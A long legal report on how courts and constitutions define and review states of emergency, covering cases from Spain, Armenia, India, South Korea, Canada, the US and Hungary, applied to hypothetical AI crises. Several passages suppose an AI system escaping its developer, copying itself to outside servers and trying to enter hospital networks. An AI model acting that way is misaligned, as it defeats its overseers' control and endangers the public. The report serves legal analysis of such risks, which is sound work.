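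Spanish judges have disagreed about whether a crisis without unrest can disrupt public order. In July 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled, by six votes to five, that the COVID-19 lockdown had suspended freedom of movement, so the government should have declared a state of exception instead of a state of alarm. *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia* (Garrido López, 2026) says the majority interpreted "public order" broadly. The majority reasoned that once a natural emergency becomes disruptive enough, it should be judged by its effects rather than its cause. One of the dissenting judges, Conde Pumpido (2021), replied in *Voto particular* that a state of exception requires a grave disturbance of public order, and that the pandemic had not caused one.

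The majority's reasoning would help a government facing an AI crisis that had paralysed daily life without causing riots. But in November 2024, as Garrido López explains, the court expressly overruled the definition of a suspended right that had led it to require a state of exception. A government that relied on the 2021 ruling would therefore be taking a risk.

### Protest and violence in Armenia

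Unrest that counts as an emergency under a national constitution may still not count as one under a human-rights treaty. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether mass protests with some violence had threatened the life of the nation.

In February 2008 Armenia's prime minister, Serzh Sargsyan, won a presidential election that many believed was flawed. Opposition supporters gathered every day in central Yerevan, sometimes in the tens of thousands. Early on 1 March, after nine days of protest, the police cleared the square, apparently without warning and with excessive force.

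Thousands of people then gathered elsewhere in the city centre, and clashes broke out in the surrounding streets. Some protesters built barricades, burned vehicles and threw petrol bombs, while the police used tear gas, stun grenades and rubber bullets. Ten people died, eight of them civilians.

At about 10.30 that night, the outgoing president declared a 20-day emergency in Yerevan. His decree banned rallies and strikes and limited media reports on domestic affairs to official information. Armenia also derogated from the European Convention. The disorder stopped within hours, but security officers twice prevented an opposition newspaper from printing an issue. Its publisher, Dareskizb, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

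#### Why the derogation failed

The judges accepted that this was a serious public order situation, but ruled that the government had not shown convincingly that it threatened the life of the nation. They gave several reasons:

- The main crowd appeared to have stayed peaceful, while small groups committed the violence in nearby streets.
- There was no evidence that the violent protesters had firearms, or that protesters had caused any of the deaths.
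- The police operation that morning might have contributed to the violence, which did not look like a planned uprising or an attempted coup.
- No Armenian court had apparently ever reviewed whether the emergency was necessary.

The judges did not ask whether the measures were strictly required, because the derogation had already failed at this first stage. They applied the Convention as they would in normal times and found that the ban on the newspaper violated freedom of expression.

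The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2021) emphasises the government's active role in the escalation. The judges were a little more cautious, saying they lacked the material to establish how events got out of hand. The blog's reading gained some support in September 2025, when the court ruled in a case about the same day. It found that the state had violated the right to life of all but two of the victims, according to Pan.am's *ECHR* (2025), an Armenian news report.

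Ten deaths in one day were therefore not enough to establish an emergency in Armenia. The violence lasted only that day and took place on the edges of a largely peaceful protest, whereas the Irish government in *Lawless* could point to a secret army whose attacks were increasing. A government facing riots over AI would need evidence that the violence was organised, or so widespread that the police could not contain it. Its case would be weaker if the police had provoked the violence.

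### Election deception

Suppose AI-generated recordings convince many people that officials rigged an election, and events then unfold as they did in Yerevan. The treaty test would probably give the same result. People would have the same right to protest peacefully, even if fake recordings had brought them onto the streets.

The government might want emergency powers to suppress the recordings themselves. Armenia tried something similar on 13 March 2008, when the president replaced the original reporting rule with a ban on "obviously false or destabilising information". That night, security officers read the opposition newspaper's next issue and again stopped its publication without giving a reason.

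Media Legal Defence Initiative, which intervened in the case, argued that falsity is hard to define and that such bans are open to abuse. It said states can already protect public order in other ways, such as laws against incitement to violence. The objection about defining falsity would be weaker for a recording that experts could prove was fake. But the Armenian ban also covered "destabilising" information, which could be true.

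Deception could also change the result of an election without causing unrest. Germany's Article 91 might still apply, because it does not require violence and a stolen election could endanger the democratic order, but the extra police it allows would not correct the result. A court may be able to do so under ordinary law. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of online manipulation. Romania held a new election in May 2025 without declaring a state of emergency.

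Governments can also exaggerate such dangers. South Korea's president cited doubts about the security of the election commission's computers when he defended his 2024 declaration of martial law.

### Economic hardship and financial emergencies

The Siracusa Principles, as published by the UN Economic and Social Council, state, "Economic difficulties per se cannot justify derogation measures." "Per se" means that hardship is not enough by itself. If a crash left much of the population without food or led to an armed uprising, the government could still rely on those consequences to justify derogation.

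The rule makes sense because suspending rights does little to end a recession, and governments can usually change taxes, benefits and public spending through ordinary law. During its debt crisis, Greece cut public-sector pay and pensions without derogating from the European Convention. Public servants complained that the cuts violated their right to property. The International Law Association reports that the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in 2013 because an exceptional crisis, unprecedented in recent Greek history, justified them.

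States do declare economic emergencies. The International Law Association lists them among seven typical kinds of emergency, although it notes that people do not usually associate them with a traditional state of emergency. In December 2023 Argentina's government issued an emergency decree when 40 per cent of the population lived in poverty and inflation was 160 per cent. It proposed to privatise more than 40 public companies and restrict demonstrations. Argentina did not notify the other parties to the American Convention, so the decree is poor evidence that an economic crisis can justify a derogation.

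An earlier crisis in Argentina is closer to the indirect route. In December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals to stop a run on the banks. Looting and protests spread, and the president declared a state of siege. The constitutional ground for the declaration was internal unrest, so the banking crisis mattered legally because of the disorder that followed it.

#### India's Article 360

India's constitution has a clause for financial emergencies, separate from the one on "internal disturbance" that its government used in 1975. Under Article 360, the president can proclaim a financial emergency if satisfied that something threatens "the financial stability or credit of India" or of any part of its territory. The proclamation lapses after two months unless both houses of parliament approve it.

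Article 360 of India's constitution allows a financial emergency based on the effects of a crisis, whatever its cause, so a crash caused by AI would count in the same way as one caused by a war or a bad harvest. The powers are narrow and mostly concern public money. The central government can tell the states how to manage their finances and can order cuts to the pay of public employees, including judges. The article does not suspend fundamental rights. India has never used it, even in 1991, when the country almost ran out of foreign currency.

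### Two economic variants

#### Unemployment doubles within a year

Suppose AI replaces so many workers that unemployment doubles within a year, and the people affected protest peacefully. The United States is far from this now, with unemployment at about 4 per cent. Doubling that rate would bring it to about 8 per cent, below the 2009 peak of about 10 per cent.

The first variant would not meet the treaty threshold. Many families would suffer, but shops, courts and hospitals would still be working, and parliament would have time to pass laws on benefits or retraining. In early 2013 more than a quarter of Spain's workforce was unemployed, but the government did not declare any of the three states in the 1981 law. The protests in this variant would not strengthen a government's case for declaring an emergency either, since peaceful assembly is a protected right.

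A tripling of unemployment would still not count as an emergency unless the hardship began to threaten people's physical safety or the functioning of institutions. If protests turned into riots, the government would have to meet the same standard of evidence that was applied to Armenia.

#### A market collapse closes the banks

In the second variant, AI trading systems react to one another's sales, and share prices collapse in a single day. Several banks suffer huge losses, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the government closes every bank to stop the run.

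Here the danger is actual and affects the whole country. Whether it threatens the organised life of the community depends mainly on how long the banks stay closed and whether cards still work. After one day, most people would still have food and some cash. After several weeks without any means of payment, the situation would be closer to the longer outages in Case A1, though hospitals would still have power.

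The government would struggle to show that normal measures were inadequate. Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks in 2013, and Greece did so for three weeks in 2015 while limiting cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. Neither country derogated from the European Convention. But both kept some payments going, so a complete failure of the payment system would be a harder case.

National laws would treat the two variants differently.

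| Law | Unemployment doubles, with peaceful protest | Market collapse closes the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Article 91 | No | Only if the consequences endanger the state or its democratic order |
| Spain, state of exception | No | Only if the closure gravely disrupts public order or essential public services |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | No, since unemployment is not a listed harm | Possibly, since disruption to the supply of money is listed |
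| India, Article 360 | Only if it threatens the country's finances or credit | Probably |

Even if the closure met the British definition of an emergency, new rules might not be urgently needed, because the Bank of England already has extensive powers to deal with failing banks.

The United States has used emergency powers to stop a banking panic. In March 1933 President Roosevelt issued a proclamation closing every bank in the country. He relied on a 1917 wartime statute, though it was doubtful that the statute applied, and Congress approved his action three days later. If AI systems caused a similar panic today, the government would also have to stop those systems from trading, but regulators and stock exchanges can usually suspend trading under ordinary law.

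## Who decides whether an emergency exists, and can courts check?

A legal definition of an emergency limits a government only if somebody outside the government can apply it. In most countries the government declares the emergency. Parliament may then have to approve the declaration, and a court may review it months or years later.

Courts differ in how closely they are willing to check a government's claim that an emergency exists. South Korea's Constitutional Court has decided for itself whether a crisis existed. Canadian courts have asked whether the government had reasonable grounds to believe one existed, while American courts have mostly left the question to the president.

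### South Korea's martial law

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" if troops are needed for a military purpose or to keep public order. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, in peacetime. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but enough members got inside to vote to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 4 April 2025 the eight judges of the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office.

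Yoon had argued that no court could review his declaration of martial law because it was a political question. The judges rejected this, explaining that impeachment exists to protect the constitution from officials who violate it, so they could review even a highly political decision (*SPECIAL NOTE*, The Korea Herald's translation of the verdict as read out in court).

The judges then compared the facts with Yoon's claim that the opposition was paralysing the government through impeachments, legislation and budget cuts. They acknowledged that the Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions, but only two of those cases were in progress when he declared martial law. The laws he objected to had not taken effect, and the 2024 budget was still in force. If the Assembly had abused its powers, Yoon could have used ordinary constitutional remedies, such as sending bills back for reconsideration.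 He also said he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public, but the judges found this was not a lawful purpose.

#### The election computers

Yoon's other justification was alleged election fraud. He sent troops to the National Election Commission to inspect its computer systems, and later said martial law had been necessary partly because the commission would not address concerns about hacking.

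The National Intelligence Service did find vulnerabilities on the commission's servers in 2023. ICTJ's *South Korea Election Official Rejects Impeached President’s Fraud Claims* describes testimony by a former official of the service that the inspection covered only computer security and made no findings on fraud. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Conflicting Claims by President Yoon*, the service said that someone could have broken in and manipulated the system, but that it had not confirmed anyone had.

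This is the nearest precedent for a government citing a digital weakness as grounds for an emergency, and the judges rejected that argument for two reasons. The first was that suspicion does not amount to a crisis, though the English translations word this slightly differently. The Herald's version refers to an "immediate and grave crisis situation", and Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) to "the actual occurrence of a grave crisis". Korea Pro's wording is closer to the full judgment, which a South Korean judge has translated. As quoted in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025), the full judgment requires an "actual crisis" that the police cannot manage alone and rules out martial law "merely in anticipation of a possible crisis".

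The second reason was that the election commission had announced fixes for most of the vulnerabilities before the general election of April 2024. It had also added safeguards that did not depend on the servers, including round-the-clock camera footage of stored ballots and a manual check during counting.

The judges did not need to examine the servers to reach this conclusion. They relied on the commission's account of its repairs and on the difference between a weakness and an attack that exploits it. A court could reason similarly about an AI model that can break into banks but has not done so.

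The ruling does not decide the harder case in which investigators find that hackers are changing votes and the commission refuses to act. That might be an actual crisis, but the government would still have to explain why it needed soldiers. The judges said that suspicions of election fraud should be resolved through political, institutional and judicial means.

South Korea's requirement of an actual crisis is stricter than the European test, which also accepts an imminent one. But it applies to martial law, the most drastic of the country's emergency powers. Article 76 of the constitution allows emergency orders under different conditions during natural disasters and economic crises, so the 2025 ruling does not necessarily bar all preventive action.

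Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, notes that South Korean courts had condemned earlier abuses of emergency powers only after the country became a democracy. After Yoon declared martial law, the judges ruled within four months, but the National Assembly had already ended martial law on the night he declared it.

### Canada's convoy case

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines a national emergency as an "urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature" that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. It must also do one of two things:

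- seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians, on a scale or in a way that exceeds a province's capacity or authority;
- seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

The Act has separate rules for different kinds of national emergency. A "public order emergency" must arise from threats to the security of Canada, as defined in the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The relevant part requires the threat or use of serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Cabinet can declare such an emergency if it "believes, on reasonable grounds" that one exists and that special temporary measures are necessary.

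In January and February 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions blocked the centre of Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks. Others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the federal government declared a public order emergency, the first use of Canada's Emergencies Act. It banned some gatherings and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of certain participants.

A mandatory public inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it had not. Mosley acknowledged that he had hindsight and a fuller record than the ministers had, and wrote that he might have agreed with them if he had been in their place at the time. On 16 January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision. The court's summary of the judgment, *2026 FCA 6*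 (2026), states that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or that existing laws could not resolve the situation.

#### How the judges reviewed the decision

The appeal judges asked whether cabinet had acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds to believe that Canada's security was under threat, not whether it actually was. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a blog post whose author had assisted lawyers for one of the challengers, quotes the test at length. Cabinet has wide discretion over whether to use the Act once its conditions are met, but the judges treated the conditions as objective legal requirements.

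The government argued that "serious violence" includes making critical infrastructure unusable, because this is as dangerous as damaging it. The judges found this reading unreasonable, partly because it could cover protesters who block a pipeline or a railway. Their reasoning would make it harder to show serious violence in Case A1, where the attack disables payments and power but destroys nothing. A1 is still a stronger case than the convoy because forty people die, and because the CSIS definition also covers sabotage.

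The judges also considered how cabinet had treated CSIS's advice that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada. Cabinet did not have to accept this advice, but the judges said it should have carried "substantial weight", since investigating such threats is one of the agency's main jobs. If ministers doubted the assessment, they could have asked for another. A senior official did request one on 14 February, but nobody prepared it before the declaration.

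The government also could not fill gaps in its reasoning later. Its lawyers argued that the armed forces lacked the training and equipment to help the police, but the judges replied that cabinet should have provided evidence of this when it made the decision. They noted that the authorities had cleared most of the blockades without using the Act. The main evidence of possible violence was a cache of guns and ammunition at Coutts, Alberta, and the judges considered this evidence insufficient.

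Finally, the parties disagreed about which documents a court may see. The government wanted to limit the judges to the relatively small file that formally went to the Governor in Council, the body that issues proclamations on cabinet's advice. The judges called the idea that this body was a separate decision-maker a fiction, and they accepted evidence from the public inquiry. Under a narrower rule, they would not have seen much of what ministers knew, including the advice ministers had rejected.

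#### The appeal to the Supreme Court

These rulings are not final. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil-liberties groups. As is usual, it gave no reasons (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). Deadlines for written arguments run as late as May 2027, and there is no hearing date yet (Supreme Court of Canada, 2026, docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*).

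The Canadian government argues that the lower courts claimed to be deferential but applied their own view of what was reasonable. It accepts that emergency measures should be a last resort, but denies that they should be available "only in the most dire and extreme circumstances" (submission quoted in The Canadian Press, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026).

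The inquiry's conclusion helps the government here. If a judge who spent months on the evidence thought the standard had been met, it is harder to say that no reasonable cabinet could have thought so. The government's case is weakest on the wording of the Act, because a court's deference on the facts does not help if "serious violence" does not include an economic blockade.

### American findings of emergency

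American courts rarely decide whether a national emergency exists, partly because the National Emergencies Act does not define the term. But courts have been almost as reluctant to apply the phrase "unusual and extraordinary threat" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1986), opponents of the US trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the country posed no such threat. A federal court in Massachusetts held that this was a political question, which the constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington used similar reasoning to reject a claim that there was no real emergency at the southern border.

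Some older rulings are less deferential. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court considered a rent-control law passed because of a wartime housing emergency. It said that a court may not ignore an obvious mistake about facts on which a law's validity depends, and that a law justified by an emergency can lapse when the emergency ends. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), it ruled against a Texas governor who had declared martial law and used troops to restrict oil production. The governor had some discretion to decide whether there was an emergency, but courts could decide whether he had exceeded that discretion.

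Modern courts mostly control presidents by examining which powers an emergency declaration gives them. In a 2020 border-wall case, a federal appeals court ruled that the construction did not meet the statute's requirement that it be necessary to support the armed forces. The court did not rule on whether an emergency existed.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the 1977 Act to impose tariffs. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. It did not decide whether either emergency existed, or whether decades-long trade deficits could be an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The declarations could therefore still support measures the Act does allow, such as freezing foreign assets.

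A lower court had come closer to reviewing the emergency. The Court of International Trade ruled in May 2025 that the tariffs over drug trafficking did not "deal with" the declared threat, as the Act requires, because they only put pressure on other governments. The court took the threat as given but required a real connection between it and the response. The Supreme Court did not need to rule on that requirement.

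If a president declared an emergency over an AI model, judges would probably ask whether Congress had authorised the particular measure, such as seizing the company's servers, rather than whether the model was dangerous.

### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights gives governments latitude, called the "margin of appreciation", in judging whether an emergency exists, because national authorities are closer to events and so usually better placed to judge. The margin on this question is wide but has limits, as the failure of Armenia's derogation over the Yerevan protests shows. It applies only between a state and the international court. In the British detention case, the Court held that the margin does not govern how national courts review their own government, so those courts may be stricter.

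### What is different about AI evidence

Courts already deal with secret and technical evidence. The tribunal in the British detention case examined intelligence that the detainees could not see. The government had that intelligence and could show it to the judges. But in Case C, the model, the test results and the computer logs belong to a private company, and ministers may know only what the company has chosen to report.

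Redaction makes it harder for courts to check whether an emergency exists. A judge who had only the redacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, would have to take much of its conclusion on trust. The company may have a good reason for removing evidence, such as keeping others from copying a dangerous technique, but the judge cannot assess that reason without seeing what was removed.

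A company might also understate a danger to avoid being shut down, or exaggerate a capability to impress investors or encourage rules that burden its competitors. An emergency declaration based on an unchecked company report would therefore rest on weak evidence, even if the report later proved accurate.

Who challenges the declaration also matters. If the developer sues, it can produce its own records and may know more than the government. A protester whose rally the government has banned, or a customer who has lost access to a service, would know much less than either, and the developer and the government might both prefer to keep the evidence secret.

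Judges can order confidential disclosure, hold closed hearings or appoint an independent expert to inspect the records. Repeating the tests could be slow and sometimes dangerous, for instance if they check whether a model can escape its test environment, so an expert could usually start with the original logs.

If a company refuses to hand over evidence, much depends on whether the government had the legal power to demand it. The Canadian appeal judges faulted cabinet for not seeking more information when it could have. By the same reasoning, a government would have a weak case if it relied on a press release when it could have inspected the model. A court should probably be more lenient if ministers asked for the records but could not compel the company to provide them, because otherwise a company could defeat any emergency measure by withholding the proof.

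#### When experts disagree

A judge can review an emergency declaration without deciding which AI expert is right. In Canada, the judges asked whether cabinet had enough evidence and how it had treated its own specialists' assessment. A British court could ask similar questions about the AI Security Institute. If the institute had tested a model and found no immediate danger, ministers would need a good explanation for declaring an emergency anyway. They could still disagree with the institute, particularly if they had intelligence that someone was about to steal the model.

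How much a court can check also depends on what experts disagree about. Investigators can often use records to settle whether a system has copied itself to a particular server. Nobody can settle in court whether AI will cause a catastrophe within two years, but a judge can check whether that forecast had a reasonable basis and whether the law allows emergency action based on forecasts, which South Korea's martial law test does not.

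#### The case for deference

The main argument for leaving these decisions to ministers is speed. They may have a few hours to act on incomplete information, while a court sees the case after everyone knows what happened. Judges also have less technical help than a government and do not answer to voters if people die. A minister who expects a court to overrule an emergency decision may wait too long to make it.

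These are good reasons for judging ministers on what they knew at the time, but weaker reasons for courts to refuse to review the decision at all. The public can see a flood or a riot, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can check a claim about its unreleased model. That makes the claim easier to exaggerate and independent review more valuable.

Later review may come too late to undo the harm. The first Canadian judgment came almost two years after the declaration. A court can act sooner by temporarily suspending a measure, but in an AI case it would have to weigh two irreversible harms. A developer might lose months of work or its lead over competitors under a halt, while a model that escaped or leaked could not be recalled. A judge might reasonably allow a short halt on limited evidence but require better evidence to extend it.

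### What a court could check in Cases B and C

Judges could check quite a lot without making their own forecast about AI, whether the government is responding to an escaped AI system (B1 and B2) or to a company's report of a dangerous capability (C).

| Case | What a court could check | What it would probably leave to the government |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Whether server records show copies outside the company's control, and whether there is evidence of a specific approaching harm | How the system is likely to behave next |
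| B2 | How far the outage extends, and whether ordinary powers over networks and servers would have been enough | Which networks to restore or disconnect first |
| C | Whether officials obtained the test results, consulted their own experts and had evidence that harm was near | How to weigh competing forecasts of long-term risk |

In all three cases, a court could also check whether the government had followed the required procedure, which needs no technical knowledge. Yoon's declaration failed on procedure as well, because his cabinet had not properly discussed it, the relevant ministers had not signed it, and he had not promptly notified the National Assembly.

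The Canadian Act shows how such a review might work. A "public order emergency" would fit B2 poorly if no person was behind the disruption. But the Act also provides for a "public welfare emergency", which can result from a real or imminent accident that may cause social disruption or a breakdown in essential services. A judge could accept that a runaway AI system was an accident and then focus on whether the disruption seriously endangered people and whether any other law could deal with it.

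Declaring an emergency would be harder to justify in B1. The escape might be an accident, but the government would need reasonable grounds to believe that it seriously endangered Canadians' lives, health or safety, or the government's ability to protect the country. Evidence that the system had tried to enter hospital networks could be enough, but an expert's general statement that escaped AI systems are dangerous probably would not be.

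In Case C, no accident has happened, and the company's report alone does not show that one is imminent. A permanent advance in AI would also have trouble meeting the requirement that the situation be temporary. A Canadian court could therefore reject a declaration without deciding how powerful the model was. A South Korean court could reject martial law even more readily, because there would be no actual crisis. An American court would probably let the declaration stand and review only how the president used it.

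## Do vague definitions lead to more emergency claims?

Courts usually review an emergency after the government has used its powers, so critics of emergency law often focus on how the law defines an emergency. They worry that vague wording lets a government call almost anything an emergency. A common example is Germany's Weimar Constitution, which allowed emergency measures when public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. Weimar governments invoked its emergency provisions more than 200 times, according to Dacar. But they also faced attempted coups, hyperinflation and a deadlocked parliament, so we can't tell from that number how much the wording contributed.

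A vague trigger also differs from a broad one. A clause that lists earthquakes, epidemics, strikes and riots is broad, but people can usually agree whether one of those events has happened. A clause about threats to "the public good" is vague, because people can disagree about what it covers even when they agree on the facts.

### Three separate claims

Critics of vague triggers may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

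| Claim about vague wording | Evidence that would support it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It causes more declarations | Similar countries facing similar events declare more often if their trigger is vague | Countries with many crises write looser triggers |
| It leads governments to use wider powers | Governments with vague triggers take more drastic measures, even when the law grants them the same powers | The constitution simply grants more powers |
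| It makes emergencies last longer | Emergencies outlast the original danger more often if the trigger is vague | The rules on renewal are weak |

### The cross-country studies

Most of the statistical research comes from two economists, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Their main tool is an index that rates a constitution's emergency provisions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer limits on the government. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* explains how they built it from 351 current and former constitutions. Half of the index measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare one, who must approve it and which conditions justify it. The other half measures which powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament or censoring the media.

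In this research, the score for conditions comes closest to measuring what can trigger a state of emergency. A constitution scores zero out of three if it allows emergencies only for war and natural disasters, and three if it mentions internal security or a general danger. A vaguely defined condition scores only one. The score therefore mainly measures how broad the conditions are, and a clause that hardly defines an emergency can look fairly strict.

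Emergency triggers have become broader, measured by the number of grounds a constitution lists. The average constitution with emergency provisions named about 1.0 of six possible grounds in 1950 and 1.7 in 2011. *Contracting for Catastrophe* concludes that emergencies have become easier to declare. But much of the increase came from adding natural disasters, which makes a clause broader but not vaguer. In 1950, 7 per cent of these constitutions mentioned natural disasters, compared with 38 per cent in 2017.

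#### Do governments declare more emergencies?

In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) studied declarations from 1985 to 2014. They found that when declaring an emergency was easier, governments did so more often over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. Political emergencies were more likely during an economic crisis. This fits poorly with the concerns of critics of vague wording, who worry most about political emergencies.

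The pandemic allowed a cleaner comparison, because nearly every government faced the same virus at the same time. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) tracked up to 158 countries daily until 10 May 2020, by which time 99 governments had declared an emergency. The powers a government would gain predicted whether it declared an emergency, but how easily it could declare one did not. One estimate suggested that ease mattered more in democracies than in autocracies, but the result for democracies alone was not statistically significant. The paper also concludes that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that declarations became more likely as recorded infections rose.

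The University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* instead attributes the same wave of declarations partly to neighbouring countries' influence on each other, weak democracy and poor preparation for a pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt had found no significant effect of democracy. Their *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), a study of 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, found that terrorist incidents made a declaration more likely, while election years made one less likely. The text of a constitution does not change in an election year, so governments probably also consider what voters will think.

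#### Do they use wider powers?

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and classified 115 of the resulting emergencies as unlawful. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. This is surprising, since a longer list should make it easier to stay within the law.

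That finding is weak evidence about vague wording because the group is small and "unlawful" covers improper declarations, rule-breaking during an emergency and emergencies that lasted too long, so it mixes all three claims. The finding appears in the abstract of the 2021 working paper but not in the abstract in the Journal of Legal Studies. A later study of the pandemic (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026, in *Covid and the Constitution*) also linked more permissive emergency provisions to a higher risk of unlawful behaviour, but "permissive" there describes the provisions in general, not just the trigger.

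Only one of these studies, *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021), separates the conditions score from the rest of the index and reports its effect across a large sample. It measures deaths in natural disasters, not emergency declarations. It uses data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and adjusts for how many people each disaster affected. The estimate implies that about 50 per cent more people died under constitutions with the highest conditions score than under those with the lowest. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation for their results is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But they found no sign that the effects of emergency provisions depended on whether the government had declared an emergency. The score may therefore reflect something else about these countries, such as poor administration.

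Governments can also go too far after a justified declaration. Turkey declared an emergency after the attempted coup of 2016, then dismissed more than 125,000 people from public service and closed thousands of organisations. The International Law Association cites the view of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that the declaration met European standards but the measures went beyond what Turkey's constitution and international law allowed. A stricter definition would not have prevented this, because an attempted coup would meet almost any definition of an emergency.

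Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found in *Autocratization by Decree* that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This does not prove that emergencies cause the erosion, because a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency.

#### Do emergencies last longer?

The evidence on how long emergencies last mostly concerns executive powers and renewal rules. In *State of Emergency* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries take longer to return to normal when a declaration gives the executive substantially more power. *Permanent Emergency* attributes long emergencies to open-ended standards for renewal, because constitutions contain detailed rules on how an emergency starts but too little on how it ends.

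Ireland is a good counterexample to the claim about wording. Its constitution allows an emergency only in time of war or armed rebellion, yet the International Law Association reports that the country was officially in one for almost 56 years. In 1939 parliament amended the constitution so that "time of war" could include a war that Ireland was not fighting in. Parliament ended the resulting emergency only in 1976, and immediately declared another over the conflict in Northern Ireland.

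#### What the studies leave open

None of these results isolates the effect of vague trigger wording on how often governments declare emergencies, how far they go or how long emergencies last. The ease-of-declaring score combines the trigger with rules about who declares and who approves an emergency. The conditions score covers only the trigger, but it doesn't distinguish vague wording from broad wording.

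The index also covers only constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt leave out statutes because governments can change them quickly in a crisis. That suits their purpose, but the index therefore misses the main emergency laws of Britain and the United States. Their 2018 study found that countries without constitutional emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, although the summary of the revised version, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), does not include this finding. If the finding is right, removing emergency provisions from a constitution does not reduce the number of emergencies declared.

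### India, 1975 to 1978

India is a useful test because it changed its constitution's definition of an emergency after a notorious abuse. Article 352 originally allowed a national emergency when war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" threatened the country's security. On 12 June 1975, a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. Opposition leaders demanded her resignation and announced mass protests. On the night of 25 June, the president declared an emergency on her advice, citing internal disturbance, and most of the cabinet found out the next morning.

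The government detained more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press and postponed elections. Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. In 1978 the new parliament passed a constitutional amendment that replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion". No Indian government has declared a national emergency since.

The old wording probably made the declaration easier. Gandhi could describe strikes and protests as an internal disturbance, but she would have struggled to call them an armed rebellion. But the 1978 amendment that changed the wording also required written advice from the cabinet, a two-thirds vote in each house within a month and fresh approval every six months. Any of these changes, or the memory of 1975, could explain why India has had no more national emergencies. The conditions score could not show whether the new wording mattered. Armed rebellion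 is also a question of internal security, so India's clause would probably get the highest score both before and after the change.

India gives little support to the claim about duration. The 1975 emergency lasted 21 months. The 1962 war with China and the 1971 war with Pakistan were both clear grounds for an emergency, but the emergencies declared over them each lasted more than five years. The first war took about a month and the second took 13 days.

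The 1971 emergency also complicates the claim about powers. It was still in force in June 1975, so the government already had wide powers before it declared the second emergency. The main change was in Gandhi's political position.

Later governments had other options. The central government can take over the administration of a state under "President's rule", a separate power that Bjørnskov and Voigt describe as frequently misused. In 1988 parliament restored "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency in Punjab, where separatists were waging a violent campaign. It repealed the change less than two years later, before any government had used it.

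### Hungary after 2015

Hungary's government relied on a series of grounds for emergency powers. In September 2015, with large numbers of migrants crossing the southern border, parliament created a statutory "crisis situation caused by mass immigration". The government declared one that month, extended it to the whole country in March 2016 and kept renewing it for years after arrivals had fallen. In 2016 parliament added a terrorist threat to the emergency grounds in the constitution.

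In March 2020 the government declared a "state of danger" over the pandemic. The constitution mentioned natural disasters and industrial accidents, and lawyers disagreed about whether a pandemic counted as either. A statute on disaster management did list epidemics, however. The pandemic emergency lasted, with interruptions, until the end of May 2022.

On 24 May 2022, a week before the COVID-19 state of danger ended, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger in response to armed conflict, war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. It then used its decree powers for measures including windfall taxes on banks and energy companies, which it linked to the economic effects of the war. This emergency was still in force in 2025.

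Vague wording explains only part of this history. The government had to stretch the constitution's text to cover the pandemic, but the ground added in 2022 was quite clear, since there was plainly a war in Ukraine. That ground was also very broad, because it did not require the war to endanger anyone in Hungary. The governing parties' two-thirds majority was decisive because it let them amend the constitution, and a precisely defined ground does little to restrain a government that can add another within a few weeks.

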